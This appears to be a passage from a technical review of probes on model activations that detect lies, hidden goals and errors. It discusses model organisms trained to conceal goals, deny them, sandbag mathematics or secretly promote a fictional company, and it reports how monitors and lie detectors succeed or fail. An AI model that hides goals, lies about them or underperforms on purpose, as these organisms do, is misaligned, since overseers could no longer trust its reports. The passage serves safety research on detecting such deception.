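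Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether one well-chosen instruction pair could work for every kind of deception. Across ten datasets, the original pair averaged 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. They also wrote prompts for specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Using the best probe from these prompts for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the original pair.

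These gains aren't directly comparable, because the larger one comes from picking the best probe on the test data, which inflates the score just as picking the best layer does. Part of the gain is real, since the probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. But knowing the type of deception in advance doesn't reliably identify the right probe. On 16 synthetic datasets, each built around one type, the matching probe beat the original in 12 cases and was among the top three in only 8.

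The original probe scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it partly detects departures from a role.

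### Personas that state falsehoods in character

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes respond to the facts or to the role the model is playing. The researchers wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict reality, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as the relevant persona and once as the default assistant, which gave 8,916 replies. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant got right and the persona got wrong, and they defined a lie as a reply that contradicts the assistant's usual belief.

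In the original data, the system prompt reveals the label because the persona prompt always appears with the false reply. So the researchers also placed both replies under the persona prompt. This removes the prompt as a cue but reverses two other cues, because the true reply is now less likely and goes against the instruction to play the persona.

Three further tests reverse one cue at a time:

- *Likelihood.* A game rewards false answers until the model expects the next answer to be false.
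- *Persona belief.* The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- *Compliance.* The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer uses round brackets and the false one uses square brackets.

The table shows results on Llama 3.3 70B for eight published probes, one of them in two versions, and for a new probe. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false replies as more truthful than true ones.

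| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or untruthful instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
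| Scenes where a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
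| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the published probes score well on the original prompts, but two of these fall below chance under the shared persona prompt. On the compliance test, eight of the nine published versions usually rank the false answer as more truthful. The ninth gets the compliance test right but is completely wrong on persona belief. This supports the explanation Natarajan and colleagues offered for the Boeing case, since these probes score a true answer that breaks an instruction as a lie.

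Cooney's probe dropped from 0.901 to 0.328 under the shared persona prompt. It scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues instead placed both replies under the default assistant prompt, where the model hadn't written the false reply. So the drop can't be explained simply by the model not having written the true reply under the persona prompt. Compliance could explain the drop on Llama, but some other confound must explain it on Gemma 4 31B, where the same kind of probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests and only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

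The new probe's training data includes questions that the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. For example, if the instruction is "always answer with No" and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, the correct answer is "Yes" but the compliant answer is "No". Because the training data already separates truth from compliance in this way, the probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, as the researchers say. The result under the shared persona prompt is better evidence, because the probe never saw such personas in training. That score was also at least 0.900 on both Gemma models.

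The true and false replies differ in tone as well as content. On the moon landing, the true reply cites "expert consensus" and the false one begins "It's obvious that the government". The researchers report no text-only baseline that would show how far such phrases separate the replies. They also dropped every question the assistant got wrong, so the model's beliefs match the facts throughout the data. The test can show that a probe still tracks facts the model knows when the model is playing a role, but not that the probe distinguishes a lie from a false statement in a story.

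### Lies with no instruction in the context

Developers worry most about models that acquire a hidden goal in training and conceal it without anyone telling them to. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models they train to have such a problem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to deny something may have learned the denial without believing it to be false.

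Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 organisms of seven types on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that the organisms held these beliefs, the researchers discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Because the organisms had been trained on such reasoning, it might not reflect what they compute, so the researchers also looked for the belief in new situations, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms built on the newer Qwen model acted on the belief in 78% of these cases.

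The table gives median results for three detectors on ordinary prompted lies and on these trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
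| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranks trained lies above honest replies 75% of the time, but its threshold, set on ordinary replies, no longer separates them. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning reveals the lie.

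To find the cause of the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen models the gender organisms' instructions as a system prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so they attribute its weaker performance on the trained versions to fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned models run without the instructions in their context, so a probe that relied partly on the instructions would show the same drop.

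### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a training set that avoids several of these cues. They leave intent aside and aim to detect knowing falsehoods. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of statements in a model's final reply and $C$ everything before it, including the model's reasoning. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for model $M$ if

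$$\text{there is an } s \in \mathcal{S} \text{ such that } \mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

A model tells a known lie when it believes, in that context, that at least one of its statements is false. A true statement counts if the model believes it is false, but not if it is merely misleading.

The researchers accept three kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief: the context clearly shows it, the model gives the opposite answer once the experimenter removes a pressure or incentive, or training instilled it. They call a falsehood *contextual* if the evidence is in the context, so the transcript alone is enough to identify it, and *introspective* otherwise. For example, reporting success after a tool returned an error is contextual, but denying a hidden goal is introspective, because the transcript doesn't show whether the model has the goal.

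Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, since the same labels work for any competent model. The dataset, called FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In about three-quarters of them, a truthful or deceptive answer precedes a question such as "Did you answer accurately?":

| First answer | Follow-up reply "Yes" | Follow-up reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | honest | false |
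| Deceptive | false | honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label, so a probe has to relate the two. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the dataset exactly by label and controlled for length and number of messages. A model's own text may produce different activations from text that someone else wrote. Where models had generated their own lies, the researchers therefore added transcripts with text from other sources, so that a probe couldn't rely on authorship. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

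Their best probes also detected sabotage by AI agents in a test called SHADE-Arena, with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

In two of the three tests for introspective falsehoods, the visible text can still reveal the label. One gives a model a multiple-choice question with a hint that contradicts its usual answer, then asks whether it would have answered the same way without the hint. A reader who knows the subject can often see that the model has argued for the wrong option. The other uses politically sensitive questions that Chinese models sometimes answer falsely, and another language model reads the answers and labels them. Only the tests with hidden goals come close to holding the text fixed.

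### The same denial from two models

In the main hidden-goal comparison, two organisms deny having a goal that only one of them has, so one is lying and the other is telling the truth. The transcripts omit the models' reasoning so that they have the same structure. The probe, a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange, separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on the training distribution, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

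This is a much harder test than comparing a lie with a different, true sentence. But it involves one goal and two models, so the label always matches the model. A probe that only recognised which model it was reading would also score perfectly. A crossed design would include a second goal:

| | Denies goal 1 | Denies goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, which has goal 1 | lie | true |
| Model B, which has goal 2 | true | lie |

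If $s_{A1}$ is the probe's average score when model A denies goal 1, and so on, the effect of lying is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{A1} - s_{A2}) + (s_{B2} - s_{B1})\big]$$

Any constant that a model or a goal adds to every score cancels out of the estimated effect of lying. A probe that gave 5 to everything from model A and 1 to everything from model B would separate the first column perfectly, but its scores would show zero effect of lying.

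This explanation is less likely because Hollinsworth and colleagues never trained their probe to tell the organisms apart, but it is still possible because even a random direction can separate two groups whose average activations differ. Their scoring method also partly guards against it. In the hidden-goal evaluations with the reasoning removed, they append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the probe's score for the answer "No" from its score for "Yes". This cancels anything the model's identity adds equally to both scores.

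Their broader evaluation covers most of the missing cells. It uses eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and compares each organism's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of the others' goals. Every comparison stays within one model, so a probe can't score well by recognising the model. The topic of the question does vary, but a fixed ranking of topics can't explain the average AUROC of 0.87. If the probes ranked the topics in the same order for every organism, the average would be about 0.5, because a high-ranked topic would raise the AUROC for the organism with that goal and lower it for all the others.

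Training could still make each organism's topic distinctive for that organism. The eighth organism, which the researchers trained themselves, addresses this. It secretly promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. With a free-tier user it has no such goal, so the same denial is true. On held-out questions about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 enterprise cases and in none of the 159 free-tier cases.

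For enterprise users, the probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest answers to other questions with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the lies. For free-tier users, it flagged only 2% of the denials at the same threshold. The weights and questions were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. But the free-tier AUROC was still 0.745, so something other than lying also raises the scores of denials about Bird Labs.

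In this comparison, the probe might be responding to differences in wording. The organism writes a new denial each time, and in the published example the wording differs between the two tiers. Forcing the same words in both tiers would rule out cues in the text. The probe might also be detecting that the goal is active rather than that the denial is false. The researchers could test this by scoring the truthful admissions the organism makes when the user gives a password. A probe that detects falsehood should give those admissions low scores.

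### What the model's own answer already reveals

A simpler method, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call the self-report baseline, uses only the next-token distribution. Its score is the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes" after the model is asked "Did you respond truthfully?" The table compares this baseline with their probe on the eight organisms. The last two columns give the share of lies caught at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

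| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Caught by probe | Caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Does badly at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
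| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise users | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

Both methods have a median AUROC of 0.91, and the probe catches a median of 40% of lies, compared with 39% for self-report. Much of the signal is therefore already available in the model's output probabilities, even though its visible answer was a denial. A developer who can ask the question and read the probabilities may not need the probe. But the two methods do well on different organisms, so combining them might catch more lies than either alone.

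The probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the organism that promotes itself, but catches only 17% of the lies. Almost everything works on Bird Labs, so results there are a poor guide to the other organisms.

The evaluation also has a selection effect that Smith and colleagues warned about. Hollinsworth and colleagues used another language model to keep only lies whose written reasoning revealed the goal. They removed the reasoning before scoring, so the probe couldn't read it, but the model had still planned these lies in writing. The evaluation doesn't test whether the probe works equally well on lies that a model never spells out.

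### How much of the earlier negative result remains

On the seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues, the new probe has a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The 0.94 comes from activations computed with the model's reasoning in the context, where the model states its goal and its plan to deny it. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, the median for the same organisms is 0.90.

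Anyone using a linear probe should expect a smaller improvement. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so about half or more of the improvement comes from the larger probe. The rest comes from some mix of training data, questions and other differences that Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated.

The organism that does badly at mathematics in English remains difficult for the probe, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has this behaviour when nothing in the conversation brings it up. As evidence, they cite another method, in which a language model answers questions about the activations. This organism was also the hardest for that method, though the AUROC was higher, at 0.80. When they added an earlier turn in which the organism answered a mathematics question badly, the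 probe's AUROC rose to 0.93.

The added turn may have reminded the model of its goal, but it also put a wrong answer in the transcript just before the model denied underperforming. That made the denial much more like the contextual falsehoods the probe learned from, so the rise to 0.93 doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. If researchers treat a missed lie as a sign that the model didn't believe it was lying, they need evidence independent of the probe about what the model believed, because otherwise no result could count against the probe.

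## Choosing the monitoring question the probe can answer

The probe built by Hollinsworth and colleagues ranked the self-promoting organism's lies well but caught few of them at a low false-positive rate. It could help a reviewer decide which replies to read first, but it could not serve as a dependable alarm. A probe's value therefore depends on what the monitor is for. An error probe might rank errors better than output confidence does, catch errors that confidence misses, give a warning before the model writes anything, or show what causes an error and how to fix it. These abilities need separate measures because a probe can have one and lack the others.

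### Ranking errors better than confidence

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions. Each probe read the activation at one of five positions, from just before the answer to its fourth token. The confidence measure combines the probabilities of all the answer's tokens and adjusts for length. The table gives the AUROC of the probe, at its best layer and position, and of the confidence measure.

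| Model | Questions answered correctly | Probe | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | +0.032 |
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | +0.008 |
| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | −0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | −0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | −0.025 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | −0.101 |
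| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | −0.081 |

Confidence did better in five of the seven models, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With this many right and wrong answers, the difference between two unrelated scores would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 to 0.06, and only the two largest models have gaps more than twice that.

Picking the best layer and position gives the probe an advantage in this comparison, but confidence draws on the whole answer while the probe uses at most the first few tokens. Orgad and colleagues probed the token containing the answer and found that the probe did slightly better than confidence on the same dataset. So Roy and colleagues' result is good evidence against replacing confidence with an early probe, but weaker evidence against probing the finished answer.

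A probe could also separate correct from incorrect answers across questions just by recognising hard questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* removes that possibility by comparing attempts at the same programming problem. For each problem, it calculates an AUROC for distinguishing programs that pass their tests from programs that fail, then averages over problems.

DiffuCoder-7B is a diffusion model, which fills in a masked sequence over repeated steps instead of writing from left to right. The probe on it scored 0.842, and the entropy of its output scored 0.838. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the ordinary code model mentioned earlier, the probe scored slightly lower than log-probability (0.677 against 0.703). The DiffuCoder comparison includes only 19 problems with five attempts each. Five attempts give at most six pairs of a passing and a failing program. Reversing the order of one pair therefore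 changes the average by at least 1/(6 × 19), or about 0.009, which is about twice the gap between the probe and entropy.

The DiffuCoder probe detects something related to correctness, since it still scored 0.670 and 0.692 on two sets of programs that differed only by small edits, such as replacing "<" with "<=". A probe can therefore detect a real signal of correctness without clearly improving on a confidence score that takes almost no computation.

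A probe with a better overall ranking can also perform worse at the threshold a monitor uses. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in families of physics problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, against 0.727 for a predictor fitted to entropy, but with only 135 families the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive families and the entropy predictor missed 64%.

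### Catching errors that confidence misses

A probe that ranks errors less well than confidence does can still be worth running if it catches errors that confidence misses. Carmichael measures this with the exclusive catch, the share of all errors that only the probe flags when both monitors flag the same share of cases.

This number is well above zero even for a useless monitor. Suppose confidence catches a share $c$ of the errors, and a second monitor flags cases at random at rate $f$. The random monitor will flag a fraction $f$ of the errors that confidence missed, so its exclusive catch is

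$$\text{chance level} = f\,(1 - c)$$

For GPT-2, Carmichael's probe has an exclusive catch of 10.8% when each monitor flags 10% of tokens, compared with a chance level of 8.1%. That chance level implies that confidence misses 81% of the errors. When each monitor flags 20% of tokens, the exclusive catch is 14.9% and the chance level is 13.0%.

The margins look smaller as error counts. Carmichael defines an error as a token with above-median loss, so 1,000 tokens contain 500 errors. At the 10% rate, confidence flags 100 tokens and catches 95 errors. The probe flags another 100 and adds 54 errors that confidence missed, but random flagging would have added about 40. At the 20% rate, the probe adds about 75 errors, and random flagging would add about 65.

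Carmichael computed the chance level only for GPT-2, but we can calculate a minimum for every model because half the tokens are errors by his definition. A monitor that flags a share $f$ of tokens can catch at most $2f$ of the errors, so the chance level is at least $f(1-2f)$. The table compares this minimum with the exclusive catches he reports for four models.

| Flag rate | Minimum chance level | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 124M | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
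|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| 30% | 12.0% | 12.6% | 16.5% | 11.4% | 12.0% |

All of Carmichael's models converge to an exclusive catch of between 12% and 15% at the 20% flag rate. This mostly reflects the chance level, since a random monitor would score at least 12.0%, though Carmichael attributes it to a ceiling set by the structure of the errors. The probes for Mistral and GPT-2 add the most at low flag rates. Llama 3.2 3B falls below the random monitor's minimum at two of the four rates. That can happen when a probe flags many of the same tokens as confidence, because it has fewer flags left for other errors, and a probe that flagged exactly the same tokens would have an exclusive catch of zero.

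A second monitor must do more than beat chance to be worth adding, because it increases the number of cases flagged. When confidence and the probe each flag 10% of GPT-2's tokens, together they catch 29.8% of errors and flag between 15.4% and 20% of all tokens, depending on how much their flags overlap. Confidence alone catches 35% of errors when set to flag 20% of tokens. Unless the overlap is large, GPT-2's developer would do better to drop the probe and flag more tokens by confidence alone.

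Carmichael also applied probes trained on Wikipedia text to three question-answering tasks, without retraining them. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the exclusive catch at a 20% flag rate was between 10.9% and 13.4%. In the other two it was 6.6% and 4.1%. He computed no chance level for these tasks and says the results show non-overlapping catches, not that the probes beat random flagging.

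The best of these results, an exclusive catch of 13.4%, comes from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, of which the model got about 400 out of 1,000 wrong. This beats the chance level of $0.2(1-c)$ only if confidence catches more than 33% of the errors. At least 133 of the 200 answers that confidence flags would have to be wrong, compared with about 80 for random flags. A result of 10.9% would beat chance only if confidence caught more than 45% of the errors. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by shuffling the probe's scores among the cases many times and recomputing the exclusive catch each time.

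The total also doesn't show which additional errors the probe detects. Carmichael's probes were close to chance on fluent falsehoods, whereas Tan and colleagues' probes, trained on answer correctness, detected many errors that a model repeats consistently.

Fitting one predictor to both signals is a more direct test of whether a probe adds anything, because it doesn't depend on a flag rate. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a probe detected failed reasoning with an AUROC of 0.81 in each of two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while a text baseline scored 0.78 and 0.77. This advantage was statistically clear but smaller than the paper's required margin. Adding the probe's score to the baseline's inputs improved detection in both models.

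Li and colleagues similarly check whether a gain is large enough to matter, as well as whether it exists. All four of their gains from adding activations were significantly above zero, but only the gain for Llama on multiple-choice questions also met a stricter requirement that the lower end of its interval exceed 0.02.

Such a test needs the strongest available baseline. In *Confidence Without Cause*, adding activations to a model that combined the other predictors raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067. But the entropy predictor alone scored 0.727, so the gain over the strongest baseline was only 0.045.

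### Warning before the model writes anything

Some errors cause harm as soon as the output appears, for example when another program executes it. A monitor for these errors must read the activation at position zero, after the model has processed the prompt but before it has produced a token. Roy and colleagues present the ability to do this early as the main advantage of probes, since a confidence score for the whole answer doesn't exist yet. They report the following AUROCs at position zero and at position four, after four tokens of the answer.

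| Model | Position 0 | Position 4 | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.864 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.596 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.680 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |

The evidence is weak for Roy and colleagues' conclusion that larger models tend to have their strongest signal at position zero. Two of the seven tests have p-values below 0.05, but neither remains significant after the Holm correction for multiple tests. The researchers state that the Pythia 1.4B result does, but its p-value is 0.012, and with seven tests the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Each p-value also comes from a t-test on five cross-validation folds, which share most of their training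 data and so aren't independent.

For a developer who needs an early warning, however, the score at position zero only has to be useful, even if it doesn't beat the score at position four. In six of the models it is between 0.60 and 0.66. That is more than three standard deviations above 0.5, although some of the excess may come from choosing the best layer. The early warning is considerably less accurate than confidence in the finished answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe scores 0.630 at position zero, while confidence scores 0.752.

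An early warning should be compared with other signals available at the same moment. These include the text of the question, a second model's judgment of it, and the entropy of the monitored model's distribution for the first answer token, which is computed before any text appears. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe, which also reads the end of the question, scored lower than a text classifier on the dataset the probe was trained on. Roy and colleagues compared their probes only with confidence and entropy averaged over the answer, so it is unclear whether anything in the position-zero score is specific to activations.

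Early probes seem to work better for predicting what a model will do than for predicting whether it will be right. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to predict how Llama 3.1 8B would eventually respond. They wanted warnings only when the probe was confident, so they used a separate validation set to choose a threshold:

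1. Record the probe's predictions and its probability for each one.
2. Find the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions above it are correct.
3. In use, act on a prediction only if its probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise let the model respond as usual. If no threshold meets the target, never act on the probe.

The share of cases in which the probe's confidence exceeded the threshold varied widely. When the probe predicted whether the model would decline to answer, that share was 15% in one dataset of questions, 44% in another, and 83% in a set of malicious and harmless requests. More than 90% of these predictions were correct. The probe could also sometimes predict that the model would fail to produce a required format. When that format was JSON, few cases exceeded the threshold, and accuracy on one dataset fell to 84%, below the 90% target. When the probe predicted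 whether the model would have low confidence in its answer, typically only about 4% of cases exceeded the threshold.

The same approach failed to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Ashok and May suggest that predicting them requires knowledge the model lacks. Kazei makes a related distinction to explain why a refusal probe beat its text baseline more clearly than a correctness probe did. The model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations must at some point contain that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the activations need not contain that information.

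A probe that gives early warning about behaviour still needs to be compared with a text-only baseline. The 83% figure comes from a dataset where the researchers told the model to refuse malicious requests, and a classifier that reads only the request might predict many of those refusals.

### Information a model contains but doesn't use

A probe can reliably detect errors without identifying the part of the computation that goes wrong. Two studies of earlier language models show why.

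Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from the models' activations. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of model, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the model had trained on mixed tenses.

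Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. With randomly initialized embeddings and the full mixed-tense training data, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a model can encode a property its task doesn't require simply because the property was already in its inputs.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed its direction $w$ from every activation:

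$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The probe then gives every activation the same score. A new probe may find the property along another direction, so they repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to the part of the model that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

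| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Deleting part-of-speech information reduced BERT's word accuracy from about 94% to 61.9%. Deleting random directions reduced it far less, so the model was using that information or something closely tied to it. Deleting information about phrase starts did not reduce word accuracy, even though a probe could read them with 85.1% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much word accuracy fell after removal.

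Interpreting these results requires the comparison with random directions. Removing information about grammatical relations appears catastrophic, but it takes away 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random dimensions does nearly as much damage.

The result for phrase starts applies only to the final layer, and BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. It also comes from tests in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, removing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase starts when it has to guess a missing word.

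### Trying to fix errors by steering

Even when a model uses a direction, intervening on it may not correct the model's errors. Roy and colleagues took questions the models had got wrong and added their probe's direction to the activation at position zero, using six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

One explanation is that the direction correlates with errors but doesn't cause them. Another, which Roy and colleagues also raise, is that an edit at one layer and one position was the wrong kind of intervention. A third is that the models lacked the facts, since steering can't make a model recall an answer it never learned. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly.

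A correction rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues report the same result when the models sampled their answers at random, although repeated attempts would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones by luck. The experiment may therefore have had a technical fault, or the edits may have had little effect on the output. Correction rates alone can't rule out either possibility.

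The steering experiments in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* are more informative because they include random directions and count damage as well as repairs. The researchers added the probe's direction to DiffuCoder's activations at every step of generation and tested the resulting programs on 30 tasks.

| Intervention | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Towards passing | 14 |
| Towards failing | 5 |
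| Towards passing, only at positions still masked | 15 |
| Random direction, added | 15 |
| Random direction, subtracted | 14 |

Steering towards failure did far more harm than random steering, so the direction has some effect on the computation. Steering towards success gave no improvement. A separate experiment showed the same pattern, with a pass rate of 43% without steering, 39% when steered towards passing and 30% when steered towards failing.

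The paper's explanation is that the label "incorrect" contains too little information to repair a program. One program needs a different loop condition and another needs a different algorithm, but the probe's direction averages over both because they have the same label. These results come from one model, and the 30-task experiment used steering at only one layer, so a more specific edit could still succeed.

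Medical triage is a case where the model plausibly has the knowledge it needs. Basu, Patel and colleagues (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026) gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen2.5 7B, and 144 of them involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. The model's replies identified 65 of the hazards (45%), while a linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

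The researchers call this a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. This claim is too strong, for three reasons. First, an AUROC of 98.2% and a detection rate of 45% are different measures, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. Second, the program that read the replies searched for keywords and missed recommendations worded in the third person. A better version raised the detection rate to 73%. Third, physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised whether a physician wrote the text would have an AUROC of 0.83, so the probe may be partly detecting writing style.

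Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards. Their steering direction was the average difference between activations on hazards the model had caught and on those it had missed. At low strength, it corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted 5 of the 65 caught ones, causing the model to miss them. A random direction corrected 7 and disrupted 7. At the highest strength, their direction corrected 19 and disrupted 4, the best result in the study, but they ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength.

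Those figures count only hazardous cases. A model that called everything an emergency would correct every miss, so to judge the intervention we also need to know how many new false alarms it causes on the 256 harmless cases. Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends likely misses to a person.

### Monitoring without a causal role

A monitoring probe can detect errors without identifying their cause, just as a smoke alarm detects fires by their smoke. Its score only has to stay correlated with what it is supposed to detect. That correlation may break when the data change, and we can't predict which changes will break it unless we know why it exists.

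Kramár and colleagues measured this risk for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their classifiers only on short prompts and also used short prompts to set each probe's threshold. They then tested on new kinds of data, including prompts of around 900,000 tokens that contained a harmful request and large amounts of ordinary code. The table shows error rates for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts from their text.

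| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 44.0% |
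| Attention probe, scored by its highest short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

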